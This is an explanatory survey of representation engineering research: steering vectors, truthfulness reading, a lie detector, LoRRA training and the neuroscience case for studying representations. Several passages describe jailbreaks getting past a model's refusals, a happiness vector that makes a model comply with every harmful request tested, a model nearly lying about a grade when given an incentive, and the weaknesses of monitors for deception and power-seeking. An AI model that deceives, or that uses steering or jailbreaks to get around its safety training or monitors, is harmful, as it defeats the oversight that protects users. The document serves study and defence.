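The shared step now adds |μ|² to the variance along its own direction. PCA finds the step if this exceeds the variation from everything else. If the pairs in the table had differed by 5 along the irrelevant number instead of 1, the variance along it would have been 25, and PCA would have returned the wrong axis even with alternating signs. A difference of means would still have returned (4, 0), because the +5s and −5s cancel.

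For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random without knowing which one is more truthful, so some of the differences between their activations already point towards truth and others away from it.

The repeng software library, which makes steering vectors, has an option that leaves the signs out and runs PCA on plain differences. In *Two bugs in repeng*, bamdad tried this option with one fixed prompt about a concept and a list of neutral words for comparison. The resulting vector was the axis along which the neutral words differed most (cosine similarity 1.000 at every layer) and had almost nothing to do with the concept. Vectors computed from two halves of the data also agreed poorly (0.1 to 0.4), whereas a difference of means gave about 0.98. The post does not cover the more usual case in which the prompts about the concept vary too.

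The signs also affect how to read a later criticism. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, considered the ideal case where every pair differs by the same vector. A difference of means recovers that vector, but PCA finds no variation and returns no direction. They also proved that adding the difference of means to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In tests on a Llama chat model with seven behaviours, steering with the difference of means produced the wanted answer 62% to 90% of the time, compared with 32% to 68% for PCA.

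But Im and Li's formula for the method has no alternating signs. With them, the identical differences would become v and −v, and PCA would recover the line through v exactly. In Im and Li's plot for one behaviour, the positive and negative examples differ in a direction nearly at right angles to the PCA vector, as one would expect if PCA had subtracted the difference the pairs share. The experiments may therefore show mainly that PCA fails without the signs. The proof still gives a reason to prefer the difference of means when labels are available, though it is about the distance between activations, which is only a proxy for what the model writes.

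### What the labels are for

PCA finds an axis but does not determine which end is which, because the vectors v and −v fit the data equally well. Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity. This is a small problem for functions, because the researcher wrote the instructions and knows, for example, which runs used the honest one. For a concept with randomly paired texts, the researcher needs labels. Zou and colleagues score the examples, compare the scores with the correct answers, and reverse the vector if it points the wrong way.

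They also used labels to choose the layer. In one experiment on truthfulness, they found candidate directions using 50 unlabelled examples from a set of school science questions, and used 25 labelled ones to choose the sign (one of two options) and the layer. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In one test on a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 54.2% at the layer they picked using labelled examples and 64.2% at the layer that turned out to be best.

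LAT computes its directions without labels but needs a few to make them usable. It uses far fewer labels than a probe trained on thousands of labelled statements, but the procedure as a whole is not fully unsupervised.

### Reading truthfulness

The main test was TruthfulQA MC1, the multiple-choice version of the benchmark that Li and colleagues had used. Each question has one correct answer and usually four or five wrong ones. In the standard evaluation, the model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability. With LAT, the researcher puts each answer into the truthfulness template and picks the one that scores highest along the reading vector.

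For comparison, Zou and colleagues also asked each model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high". They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. The LAT figures here come from directions based on six sample questions, and the other two sources of examples gave similar averages.

| Model size (weights) | Most probable answer | Model's own rating | LAT |
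|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% |

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness, and that their low scores under standard evaluation come largely from dishonesty, meaning that they knowingly give answers that conflict with what they represent as true.

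The table supports the conclusion about the concept better than the one about dishonesty. For the two larger models, asking for a rating closes roughly three-quarters of the gap between the standard score and LAT, and a model that rates the right answer highest when asked is not hiding much. The standard evaluation measures how likely a piece of text is, which can favor misconceptions that are common in the training text. The 7-billion-weight model gives better evidence of hidden knowledge, since its ratings were hardly better than the standard score while LAT scored 26 points higher.

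Weaknesses in TruthfulQA further complicate the results. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's developers, points out that such shortcuts are available when a model sees all the options together. Zou and colleagues scored each answer separately, so their models could not compare options, but a single answer can still contain cues. *Judging by the cover*, an audit from the University of Utah, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Directions found from science questions are unlikely to have been fitted to that pattern, but any direction that happens to favour denials would score higher because of it.

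On five sets of exam-style questions, LAT was also more accurate than the models' own answers when they were prompted with a few worked examples, with average gains from 0.8 to 10.8 points. On DeBERTa, an older kind of model, it averaged 82% over six tasks, compared with 69% for contrast-consistent search. Zou and colleagues warned that with so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a small fraction of runs do much worse because PCA picks up a superficial feature that the sampled examples happen to share.

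They then added a misleading hint to the prompts, in which the user suggests a random answer. They reported that the hint reduced LAT's accuracy less than that of the models' own ratings. On TruthfulQA, the size of LAT's drop depended on where they read the activation. For the 13-billion-weight model, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 39.5% with the model's own ratings, and by about as much, from 49.7% to 37.8%, with LAT at the last token. With LAT at the middle of the word "truthfulness" in the template, it stayed at 50.6%.

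### Detecting lies

The reading vector for honesty as a function distinguished held-out runs under the honest instruction from those under the dishonest one with more than 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues then made a lie detector by summing the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token and reversing the sign, so that a high total indicates dishonesty.

The researchers also tried the lie detector on conversations with no instruction to lie. In one, a student who has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook has to report a grade, which was really a D−. The model first answered truthfully that it would say D−, but the detector reacted at the grade. The model had given a probability of 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C, so it had come close to lying. When the researchers added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly.

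The detector also reacted to phrases such as "say that I did better", in which the model was discussing lying while recommending honesty. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the direction tracks activity associated with lying, including thinking about it. They gave a handful of examples, reported no count of false alarms, and left a full evaluation to later research.

### Three ways to control a model

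To change behaviour, Zou and colleagues compared three "controllers", their term for whatever modifies the activations.

The simplest control method adds the reading vector at several layers while the model runs. Once the vector is found, this takes almost no extra computation, but it shifts every activation in the same direction whatever the input.

To make a contrast vector, the researcher runs the model on a question twice, once with "Give a truthful answer" added and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and takes the difference between the two sets of activations. The researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations of a third run, which has neither instruction. This resembles Turner and colleagues' activation addition, except that both prompts include the user's whole question and the researcher computes a new vector for each question.

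Adding a vector at one layer changes what the model computes at later layers, so vectors calculated in advance for those layers no longer fit. Zou and colleagues therefore change the earliest layer first, recompute the contrast vector for the next one, and so on. In the 13-billion-weight model they changed every third layer from layer 10, with a strength of 0.25. With the extra runs, the method takes more than three times as much computation as ordinary use.

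Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves this computation into training. It uses LoRA adapters, a standard way to fine-tune a model with less memory and computation. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small correction to some of them. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, a weight matrix in the attention part is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million numbers. Zou and colleagues used adapters of rank 8, which make the correction to such a matrix the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, with about 66,000 numbers in total.

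Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for writing particular words. LoRRA instead trains the adapters so that the activations move to a chosen target. At each step:

1. Take an instruction and a reply from a general dataset.
2. Run the frozen model on it three times: as it is, with the truthful instruction, and with the untruthful one. At each target layer, call the plain activation r and the difference between the other two v_c, the contrast vector.
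3. Set the target r_t = r + αv_c + βv_r, where v_r is an optional reading vector and α and β are strengths.
4. Run the model with its adapters on the plain text, which gives the activation r_p.
5. Adjust the adapters to reduce the loss, added up over the target layers:

L = ‖m(r_p − r_t)‖₂

The mask m is 0 at every position before the reply and 1 from the reply's start onward, so only the reply counts. The double bars stand for the length of the vector inside them.

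Suppose the plain activation is (2, 1), the truthful instruction gives (2.4, 1.3) and the untruthful one gives (2.2, 1.1). The contrast vector is then (0.2, 0.2). With α = 5 and β = 0, the values used in the honesty experiments, the target is (3, 2). The adapters have no effect at first, so r_p is (2, 1) and the loss is about 1.41. Training reduces the loss by teaching the model to produce activations near (3, 2) without an instruction to be truthful. Because β was 0, the adapters learned only from the contrast vectors and not from the reading vector.

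Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each. Merging the adapters into the weights afterwards lets the model run at its normal speed.

### The 18-point gain

Zou and colleagues tested the controllers on TruthfulQA MC1, now scored in the standard way by the most probable answer. They found the vectors using examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and replies, to keep that data separate from the test. Telling the model to be truthful did not raise its score.

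| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (their variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on the 13-billion-parameter model, the larger of the two tested, from 35.9% without control to 54.0% with the contrast vector. The contrast vector is also the method that needs the most computation. The reading vector, the method closest to a single stored "honesty direction", gained 6.5 points on that model and 3.1 on the smaller one. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention had gained 4 to 6 points on the same kind of test with different models. The large gains therefore came from making the vector depend on the question, or from training on such vectors.

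Zou and colleagues described this result as "fully unsupervised", but they used a little labelled data to choose the settings. The contrast vector needs no true or false labels, only the two instructions. They chose its strength and layers using a small set of examples with known truthful answers, and they chose which version of the LoRRA adapters to keep by its accuracy on a labelled set of science questions.

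The large gain also does not mean that the model had been lying on the questions it now got right. Adding the contrast vector makes the correct answer more probable than each wrong one. This could happen because the model draws on what it represents as true, or because text written under a truthful instruction is more cautious and more likely to deny a claim. The training directions came from ordinary instructions unrelated to misconceptions, which makes the first explanation more plausible. LoRRA also raised accuracy on science questions without such trick answers.

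### Four tests and the utility experiment

Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of experiment for judging whether a direction really represents a concept: correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. These are the four grades of evidence from the first section, running from prediction alone (correlation) to sufficiency (recovery). Termination and recovery have precedents in biology. Neuroscientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain, and geneticists remove a gene and put it back.

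They applied the first three to utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. Their dataset consists of pairs of short scenarios in which one is better than the other, and the model was the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2-Chat. They found a direction for utility in five ways:

- subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love";
- PCA on unlabelled scenarios;
- K-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled scenarios into two groups, and then subtracting one group's centre from the other's;
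- the difference of means between labelled good and bad scenarios;
- logistic regression, a linear probe trained on the labels.

To test correlation, they measured how often each direction picked the better scenario of a pair. To test manipulation, they cut 250 scenarios off partway through and had the model finish each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then judged whether the ending with the direction added was more positive than the other. To test termination, they removed the component along the direction and measured how far accuracy fell.

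Logistic regression predicted best, but adding or subtracting its direction changed the model's endings little or not at all. The Love-minus-Hate direction predicted and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably change accuracy. The difference of means did best overall across the three tests, and PCA and clustering also had clear effects in all three.

A probe can predict well but steer badly because its weights depend on how reliable a difference is, not just how large it is. If two groups of activations have the same spread and their numbers vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance. Suppose good and bad scenarios differ by (4, 1) on average, and the two numbers have variances of 16 and 0.0625. The classifier's weights are then (0.25, 16), so it relies almost wholly on the second number, where the difference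 is small but very reliable. Adding this vector to an activation barely changes the first number, where most of the difference between the scenarios lies.

An earlier post from the summer of 2023, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, which Hendrycks supervised, ran much the same comparison on the 7-billion-weight model. Logistic regression again predicted best, with about 83% accuracy, but its directions steered the model clearly worse than those from most other methods in the later layers. The Love minus Hate direction reached about 78% without any training data. Random directions scored about 60%, so accuracy counts as evidence only when it is well above that.

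The two studies got different results for removal. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* removed a direction, then trained a new classifier on fresh examples to see whether it could still find utility. In this test, clustering and PCA on single activations did poorly, and only the difference of means, PCA on paired differences and a purpose-built erasure method did well. The results may differ partly because of the different model and partly because of the stricter test, which resembles the one Gonen and Goldberg used on word embeddings. In both studies, the difference of means was the best of the simple methods.

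The utility experiment had no recovery test. Most of the paper's other experiments tested only correlation and manipulation, so they can show that a direction affects behaviour but not that the model depends on it.

### Refusing harmful requests

Adding a fixed vector is a poor way to make a model refuse harmful requests, because the same push can make it refuse harmless ones. Zou and colleagues tried a conditional push instead. With v as the reading vector for harmfulness and h as the activation, the new activation is

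h + sign(h · v) v

The formula adds the vector when the score h · v is positive and subtracts it when the score is negative. This makes harmful-looking activations look more harmful and harmless-looking ones look more harmless. It works only if zero lies between the two groups' scores. In the first section's worked example, the honest runs averaged 6.4 and the lying runs 1.4, so the formula would have moved both in the same direction unless the scores were first shifted to put the midpoint between the two averages at zero.

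The researchers used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and found a vector for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. This vector separated harmful from harmless requests more than 90% of the time, even when the request included a jailbreak, text that tricks a model into complying. Vicuna therefore still represented such requests as harmful when it complied with them.

| Condition | Refuses harmful requests, without the push | With the push | Follows harmless requests, without the push | With the push |
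|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 99% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| Jailbreak written by a person | 65% | 84% | 98% | 96% |
| Jailbreak found by computer search | 16% | 83% | 98% | 92% |

The defence worked well against the attacks that existed at the time, but the model also followed fewer harmless requests. The drop was 6 percentage points with no jailbreak and with the computer-generated one, and 2 points with the human-written one. Adding the vector unconditionally gave slightly worse results. The model refused 81% of harmful requests under the computer-generated jailbreak and followed 86% of harmless ones without an attack.

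### Other applications

The remaining experiments are brief demonstrations, and the numbers come from LLaMA-2 models of 7 or 13 billion weights:

- Power-seeking and immorality: in 30 text-based adventure games, LoRRA training against both cut the 7-billion-weight model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its game reward stayed about the same.
- Probability and risk: LAT picked the likelier of two events 92.6% of the time and the riskier of two actions 90.7% of the time, and risk calculated from the model's separate readings of probability and utility rose with its direct reading of risk.
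- Bias: when asked to describe patients with the lung disease sarcoidosis, the model made 97% of them women, and subtracting a bias vector found from examples about race reduced this to 55%.
- Facts: adding a vector made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while it still placed the Louvre in Paris.
- Topics: a vector for dogs made the model bring dogs up or avoid them.
- Memorised text: subtracting a vector cut the share of famous quotations that the model completed word for word from 89.3% to as low as 37.9%, while its accuracy on the years of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.
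- Images: LAT on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, recognised six emotions in the faces of a cartoon character with 61% to 74% accuracy.

The bias and memorisation results have the best controls. For memorisation, Zou and colleagues also tried a vector with its numbers shuffled, which left the share of exact quotations at about 85% or above. The evidence for the Eiffel Tower and dog results consists of printed examples.

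### Two warnings

To study emotion, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios, such as finding a worm in an apple, and extracted a vector for each of six emotions. Adding an emotion's vector changed the tone of the 13-billion-weight model's replies. It also had an unintended effect on whether the model complied with harmful requests. The model complied with none of 500 such requests in its normal state or with the sadness vector added, but it complied with all of them when the happiness vector was added.

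They compared this to research showing that people in a good mood are more willing to help, and warned that attackers might use emotional manipulation to get round a model's safety training. The result also matters for steering as a safety method, because it shows that a vector can undo safety training that has no obvious connection with the concept it represents. None of the happiness scenarios concerned harmful requests, and testing only whether the model became more cheerful would not have revealed the effect.

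The other warning concerns monitoring. Zou and colleagues built indicators for immorality and power-seeking and ran them on a Vicuna model with its safety training removed. Both responded when the model considered threatening children with a gun, but the immorality indicator also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. They suggested that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent. The lie detector has the same weakness, since it reacted to talk about lying.

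The broadest claim in the paper comes in an appendix on the risks of advanced AI. Zou and colleagues wrote that they had gained traction on deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share people's goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They based this on being able to influence whether a model lies. But the models in their experiments lied because an instruction or an invented situation gave them a reason to, and a hidden goal that a model pursues across many conversations may be represented differently in its activations. In a summary for general readers, Zou and colleagues wrote that there was still progress to be made before full transparency and control. They also warned in the appendix that success may lead people to worry less about deceptive AI, and that developers or countries may race harder as a result.

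## The argument from neuroscience for studying representations

Zou and colleagues took their argument for studying whole representations from "Two views on the cognitive brain", a 2021 article by the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer about a debate over how to explain the brain.

### Two ways of explaining cognition

The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between neurons. It also explains cognition this way, by describing what each neuron does to the signals it receives and which neurons it passes them to. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, explains cognition by movement within representational spaces and transformations between them. Each point in these spaces stands for a pattern of activity across many neurons, much as a point in activation space stands for one possible activation.

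Barack and Krakauer illustrate the two views with research on how monkeys perceive motion. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random, then looks left or right to report the shared direction. The Sherringtonian explanation traces the signal from neuron to neuron. In the visual region MT, some neurons respond to leftward motion and others to rightward motion. They send signals to the lateral intraparietal area, where neurons add up the difference between the two signals over time. When the total for one side reaches a threshold, the monkey looks that way. Barack and Krakauer note that later findings have challenged this account, but it still illustrates the style of explanation.

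The Hopfieldian explanation starts from the whole population of neurons. Many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area do not add up evidence individually, but their combined activity does. In a similar experiment, researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex and plotted the population's activity in a space with one axis for the motion and another for the monkey's choice. The stronger the motion, the further the activity moved along the motion axis. On the Hopfieldian view, a single neuron matters because it helps determine the population's position in this space.

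Both views give neurons and populations a role in explanation but differ on which should come first. If a ball breaks a window, the ball's speed and hardness explain the break, and its molecules explain the hardness. For a Hopfieldian, position in representational space is like the speed and hardness, and individual neurons are like the molecules. Barack and Krakauer favour this view. They argue, among other things, that a wave for help and a wave hello can be the same movement, and that a strictly neuron-by-neuron account would need a separate circuit for each meaning.

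Barack and Krakauer also use "representation" more strictly than most neuroscientists, who apply it to any signal that carries information and guides behaviour. They require a representation to be about something and to be capable of being right or wrong. The system must produce and use it. It must also be detachable, meaning that it can occur without its usual cause. To qualify, brain activity that appears whenever a person sees an aeroplane would also have to appear when the person plans a trip or imagines the flight.

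### From brains to networks

Zou and colleagues likened mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network through its parts and the circuits that connect them, to the Sherringtonian view. They presented their own program as the machine-learning counterpart of the Hopfieldian view, which they said still lacked one. They said the Sherringtonian approach had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones, and that finding circuits in networks took a lot of manual work.

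"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" (2023) also cites "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist P. W. Anderson. It uses the essay to argue that complex phenomena cannot be explained simply by working up from their smallest parts, and that each phenomenon needs units suited to it. This is a good reason to look for high-level units, but it does not show that directions in activation space are the right ones. To be a useful unit, a direction for honesty has to predict how the model behaves, whatever the details of the underlying neurons.

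The match with the two schools is also loose. Zou and colleagues say that circuits can connect "features" as well as neurons, and a feature can be a direction spread over many neurons. A circuit of such features fits the Sherringtonian view in its focus on connections, but it doesn't meet that view's requirement, as Barack and Krakauer describe it, that individual neurons carry the content.

### Directions and transformations

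In Barack and Krakauer's account, a brain computes by transforming representations, often from one space into another. A small example shows what a direction leaves out. Suppose a network must decide whether exactly one of two statements is true, and an early layer holds 1 or 0 for each statement. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) should give yes, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) should give no. No straight line separates the two groups. If a later layer adds a third number, the product of the first two, the task becomes easy:

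| Early layer | Later layer | Score along (1, 1, −2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | no |

Projecting the later layer onto the direction (1, 1, −2) gives the answer perfectly, but the direction does not describe how the network computed the third number, which is the step that made this possible.

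Most of Zou and colleagues' results are of this sort. A reading vector locates a concept in one layer's space, like the motion axis in the monkey experiment, without explaining how that activity arose. They came closest to showing a transformation when they combined readings of probability and utility from the model into a risk score. But a second model wrote the possible consequences of each action, and the researchers applied the formula themselves. The score agreed with a direct reading of risk from the model, which shows that the three readings are consistent, but not that the model computes risk this way.

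In defence of Zou and colleagues, researchers have to find the axes of a space before they can chart movement along them. Zou and colleagues called their work an early step and left trajectories and curved surfaces (manifolds) in activation space to future research. Their contrast vectors also vary with the input, and they recomputed them from layer to layer. Barack and Krakauer write that neuroscience, too, still needs a mathematical theory of the operations that act on representational spaces.

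Later evidence shows why the missing transformations matter for control. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths, one of them negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced their own behaviour but produced an unrelated third when added together. The later layers must therefore respond to the vector's length as well as its direction, in a way that no single label for the direction captures. Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, so these results do not show that a difference of means usually behaves this way. Hewitt sees no reason to consider a difference of means more natural, and leaves it to defenders of the distinction to define "natural" precisely.

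### Asking for the concept by name

Detachability is a harder test. The template in Linear Artificial Tomography names the concept, so the prompt includes both the concept's usual cause and a request to think about the concept, as if someone were shown a picture of an aeroplane and asked how much it looks like one. Accuracy fell sharply without the template, so the activations may reflect a judgement prompted by the question rather than something the model tracks without being asked.

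The paper's other experiments offer a partial answer. The honesty direction also responded when a model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The emotion scenarios contained no words that gave the emotion away, but the model's activations formed a separate cluster for each of the six emotions, and these clusters became clearer in later layers. The model therefore infers the emotion from the situation. This evidence does not fully meet the condition, because a scenario such as finding a worm in an apple is a usual cause of disgust.

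The best evidence for detachability is that Zou and colleagues' lie detector reacted when the model was discussing a lie without telling one, which they treated as a complication. If the direction represents lying in Barack and Krakauer's sense, it should do this, just as a representation of aeroplanes should be active when someone imagines a flight. Detachability makes a direction a better representation, but it can also make it less reliable as a monitor. However, the detector may have been responding only to words that often accompany lies, and the examples in the paper can't rule this out.

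The requirement that a representation can be right or wrong raises a similar difficulty. The immorality indicator responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. Either the model misjudged the text or the indicator was measuring something other than the model's judgement. Telling which would require checking whether the model went on to treat the text as immoral. The system must also use the representation, and steering experiments give some evidence of this, since adding a vector changes what the model writes. But the experimenter added the vector, so the change does not show that the model produces the same state by itself.

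### Networks that survive losing a layer

Zou and colleagues' most direct argument against circuits drew on experiments in which researchers deleted whole layers. Residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, still performed surprisingly well, and later work found similar behaviour in language models. Zou and colleagues called these findings "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition" and thought circuits were unlikely to fully explain neural networks, even in principle.

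Much of this robustness comes from the running total and doesn't conflict with the existence of circuits. Suppose one number in the stream is 30 when it reaches layer 7, and layer 6 contributed 3 of that. Without layer 6, layer 7 receives 27, which is close to the usual value. A circuit that connects layer 2 to layer 9 through the stream can also keep working, because it doesn't depend on layer 6. A network may also have several circuits for the same task. And a small average drop in performance can hide the complete loss of one skill.

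By Barack and Krakauer's stricter standard, a phenomenon seen in whole populations counts against the Sherringtonian view only if attempts to explain it through local circuits fail. The layer-deletion results alone do not show that such attempts fail.

Zou and colleagues cited evidence that a network's layers refine the same representation little by little, rather than each performing an indispensable step. If so, the representation lasts while the components that contribute to it change, which makes it more stable to study than any one component. Barack and Krakauer make a similar point about the brain, where the path through a representational space does not depend on which neurons the researchers happened to record. This is a good reason to study representations as well as circuits, but it does not show that studying circuits must fail.

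### What the methods owe to neuroscience

Nearly all of the mathematics in the 2023 paper is independent of its neuroscience. Researchers had already used the same mathematics on word embeddings and image generators, and Zou and colleagues listed that work among their forerunners.

Neuroscience contributed more to the experiments than to the argument for studying representations. The template came from the idea of pairing a stimulus with a task, and the removal test follows the logic of studies of brain damage. But such studies are just as useful to a researcher who traces connections between neurons, so borrowing their logic does not favour the Hopfieldian view.

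The analogy is strongest as a guide to what to study, rather than how to calculate it. It gave researchers a reason to look directly for representations of lying or power-seeking without waiting for someone to map the circuits behind them. Whether a language model contains such representations has to be settled by studying the model, since evidence from monkeys can't show it.

Neuroscientists had not settled their own dispute either. In August 2023, less than two months before the paper appeared, Barack and Krakauer joined six other researchers in a workshop at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) on whether the two views could be reconciled. According to the workshop's proposal, CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate the different functions of different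 cell types, the benefits of having neurons tuned to particular stimuli, and the mechanisms, such as circuits, that give rise to representational spaces. The organisers left open whether the views should merge, the Hopfieldian one should absorb the other, or both should remain as complementary perspectives. They proposed to work out which conditions in a neural circuit suit each view and to develop models that translate between them.

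Neuroscientists continued to disagree about how to interpret the low-dimensional patterns they find in neural recordings. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, a 2025 paper, describes two views. The patterns may reveal a more fundamental process, or they may just be a convenient summary of neurons whose activity is correlated because they are connected. The same question applies to a direction that PCA finds in a language model.

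### Neurons as units in 2026

The case for studying representations was stronger in 2023 because neurons looked hard to interpret. That year, an OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated a small model's neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

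In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had started the OpenAI project, argued that the field had misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they have too few neurons. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape found in both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

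Where a neuron seems to detect several things, Cammarata usually finds that one developed from another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata's 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

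*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many alternative MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these MLPs raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on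 a passage, with random text as the comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

In work from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. These topics look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires leaves out what they share. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Judging neurons by their output in this way is what gives the low rate of unrelated concepts they report, about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

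Barack and Krakauer argued that a selective neuron's activity in the brain can correlate with something without helping to compute it. This argument is weaker here, because these researchers switched neurons off and measured the effects. Arora and colleagues also built a complete procedure for tracing circuits from neurons, which weakens the objection that finding circuits takes too much manual work.

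Directions are still useful despite these results, because a neuron's output is itself a direction. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off, whereas a reading vector is added equally to every input. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, directions are useful for studying the residual stream and neurons for studying the MLPs.

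In Shone and Dunlap's tests, some neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The researchers chose these neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, which required no training or labels. Neurons chosen this way usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. Researchers without labels can therefore start from the model's existing neurons, though there is still reason to train a detector when labels are available.

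Interpretable neurons also leave the problem of how many there are. In a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
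| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person could not follow 286,000 contributions to one token, even with a clear description of each. Someone who wants to know whether the model is lying needs a summary of them, and a direction might provide one. This argument resembles Anderson's point about choosing suitable units, and it would hold even if neurons were easy to interpret.

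Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction for practical reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift away from its long-term plan of breaking models down completely into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months and to studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring them increasingly requires looking at their activations.

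## October 2023 to 2025: how the idea was received, and what the name came to cover

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #23* (4 October 2023) introduced representation engineering to non-technical readers. Its writers compared reading to a snapshot of what an AI is thinking, and control to adjusting those thoughts. On the Center's website, Zou and colleagues compared the method to an MRI scan. Both the snapshot and the MRI comparisons overstate the method, because a scan shows whatever is there, while a reading vector gives a score for one concept that the researcher chose in advance.

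### Enthusiasm and a sceptical reply

The idea reached a wider public in January 2024 through *The Road To Honest AI*, an enthusiastic post by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander concluded from the lie detector that chatbots are lying when they invent facts, such as the fake court cases that a lawyer had unknowingly cited, because their honesty score drops when they do it.

The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In the gradebook example Alexander describes, the detector reacted to a true answer where the model gave two grades almost equal probability. A drop in the score could therefore mean that the model is unsure. Alexander was more careful about the power-seeking vector, and asked whether adding it makes a model seek power or only talk about it. Alexander thought the difference might not matter much if future AI agents act through the text they write.

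Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. Alexander had compared the method with searching for a single honesty neuron, which probably works badly. Greenblatt thought it should instead be compared with a linear probe, a well-known technique, and noted that a probe was just as good at reading in the paper's own utility experiment. For control, he thought the method should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, and he did not think the paper had done this.

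Greenblatt also doubted that doing without labels saves much work. PCA finds the concept only if it is the main thing that varies in the dataset, and someone has to build such a dataset.

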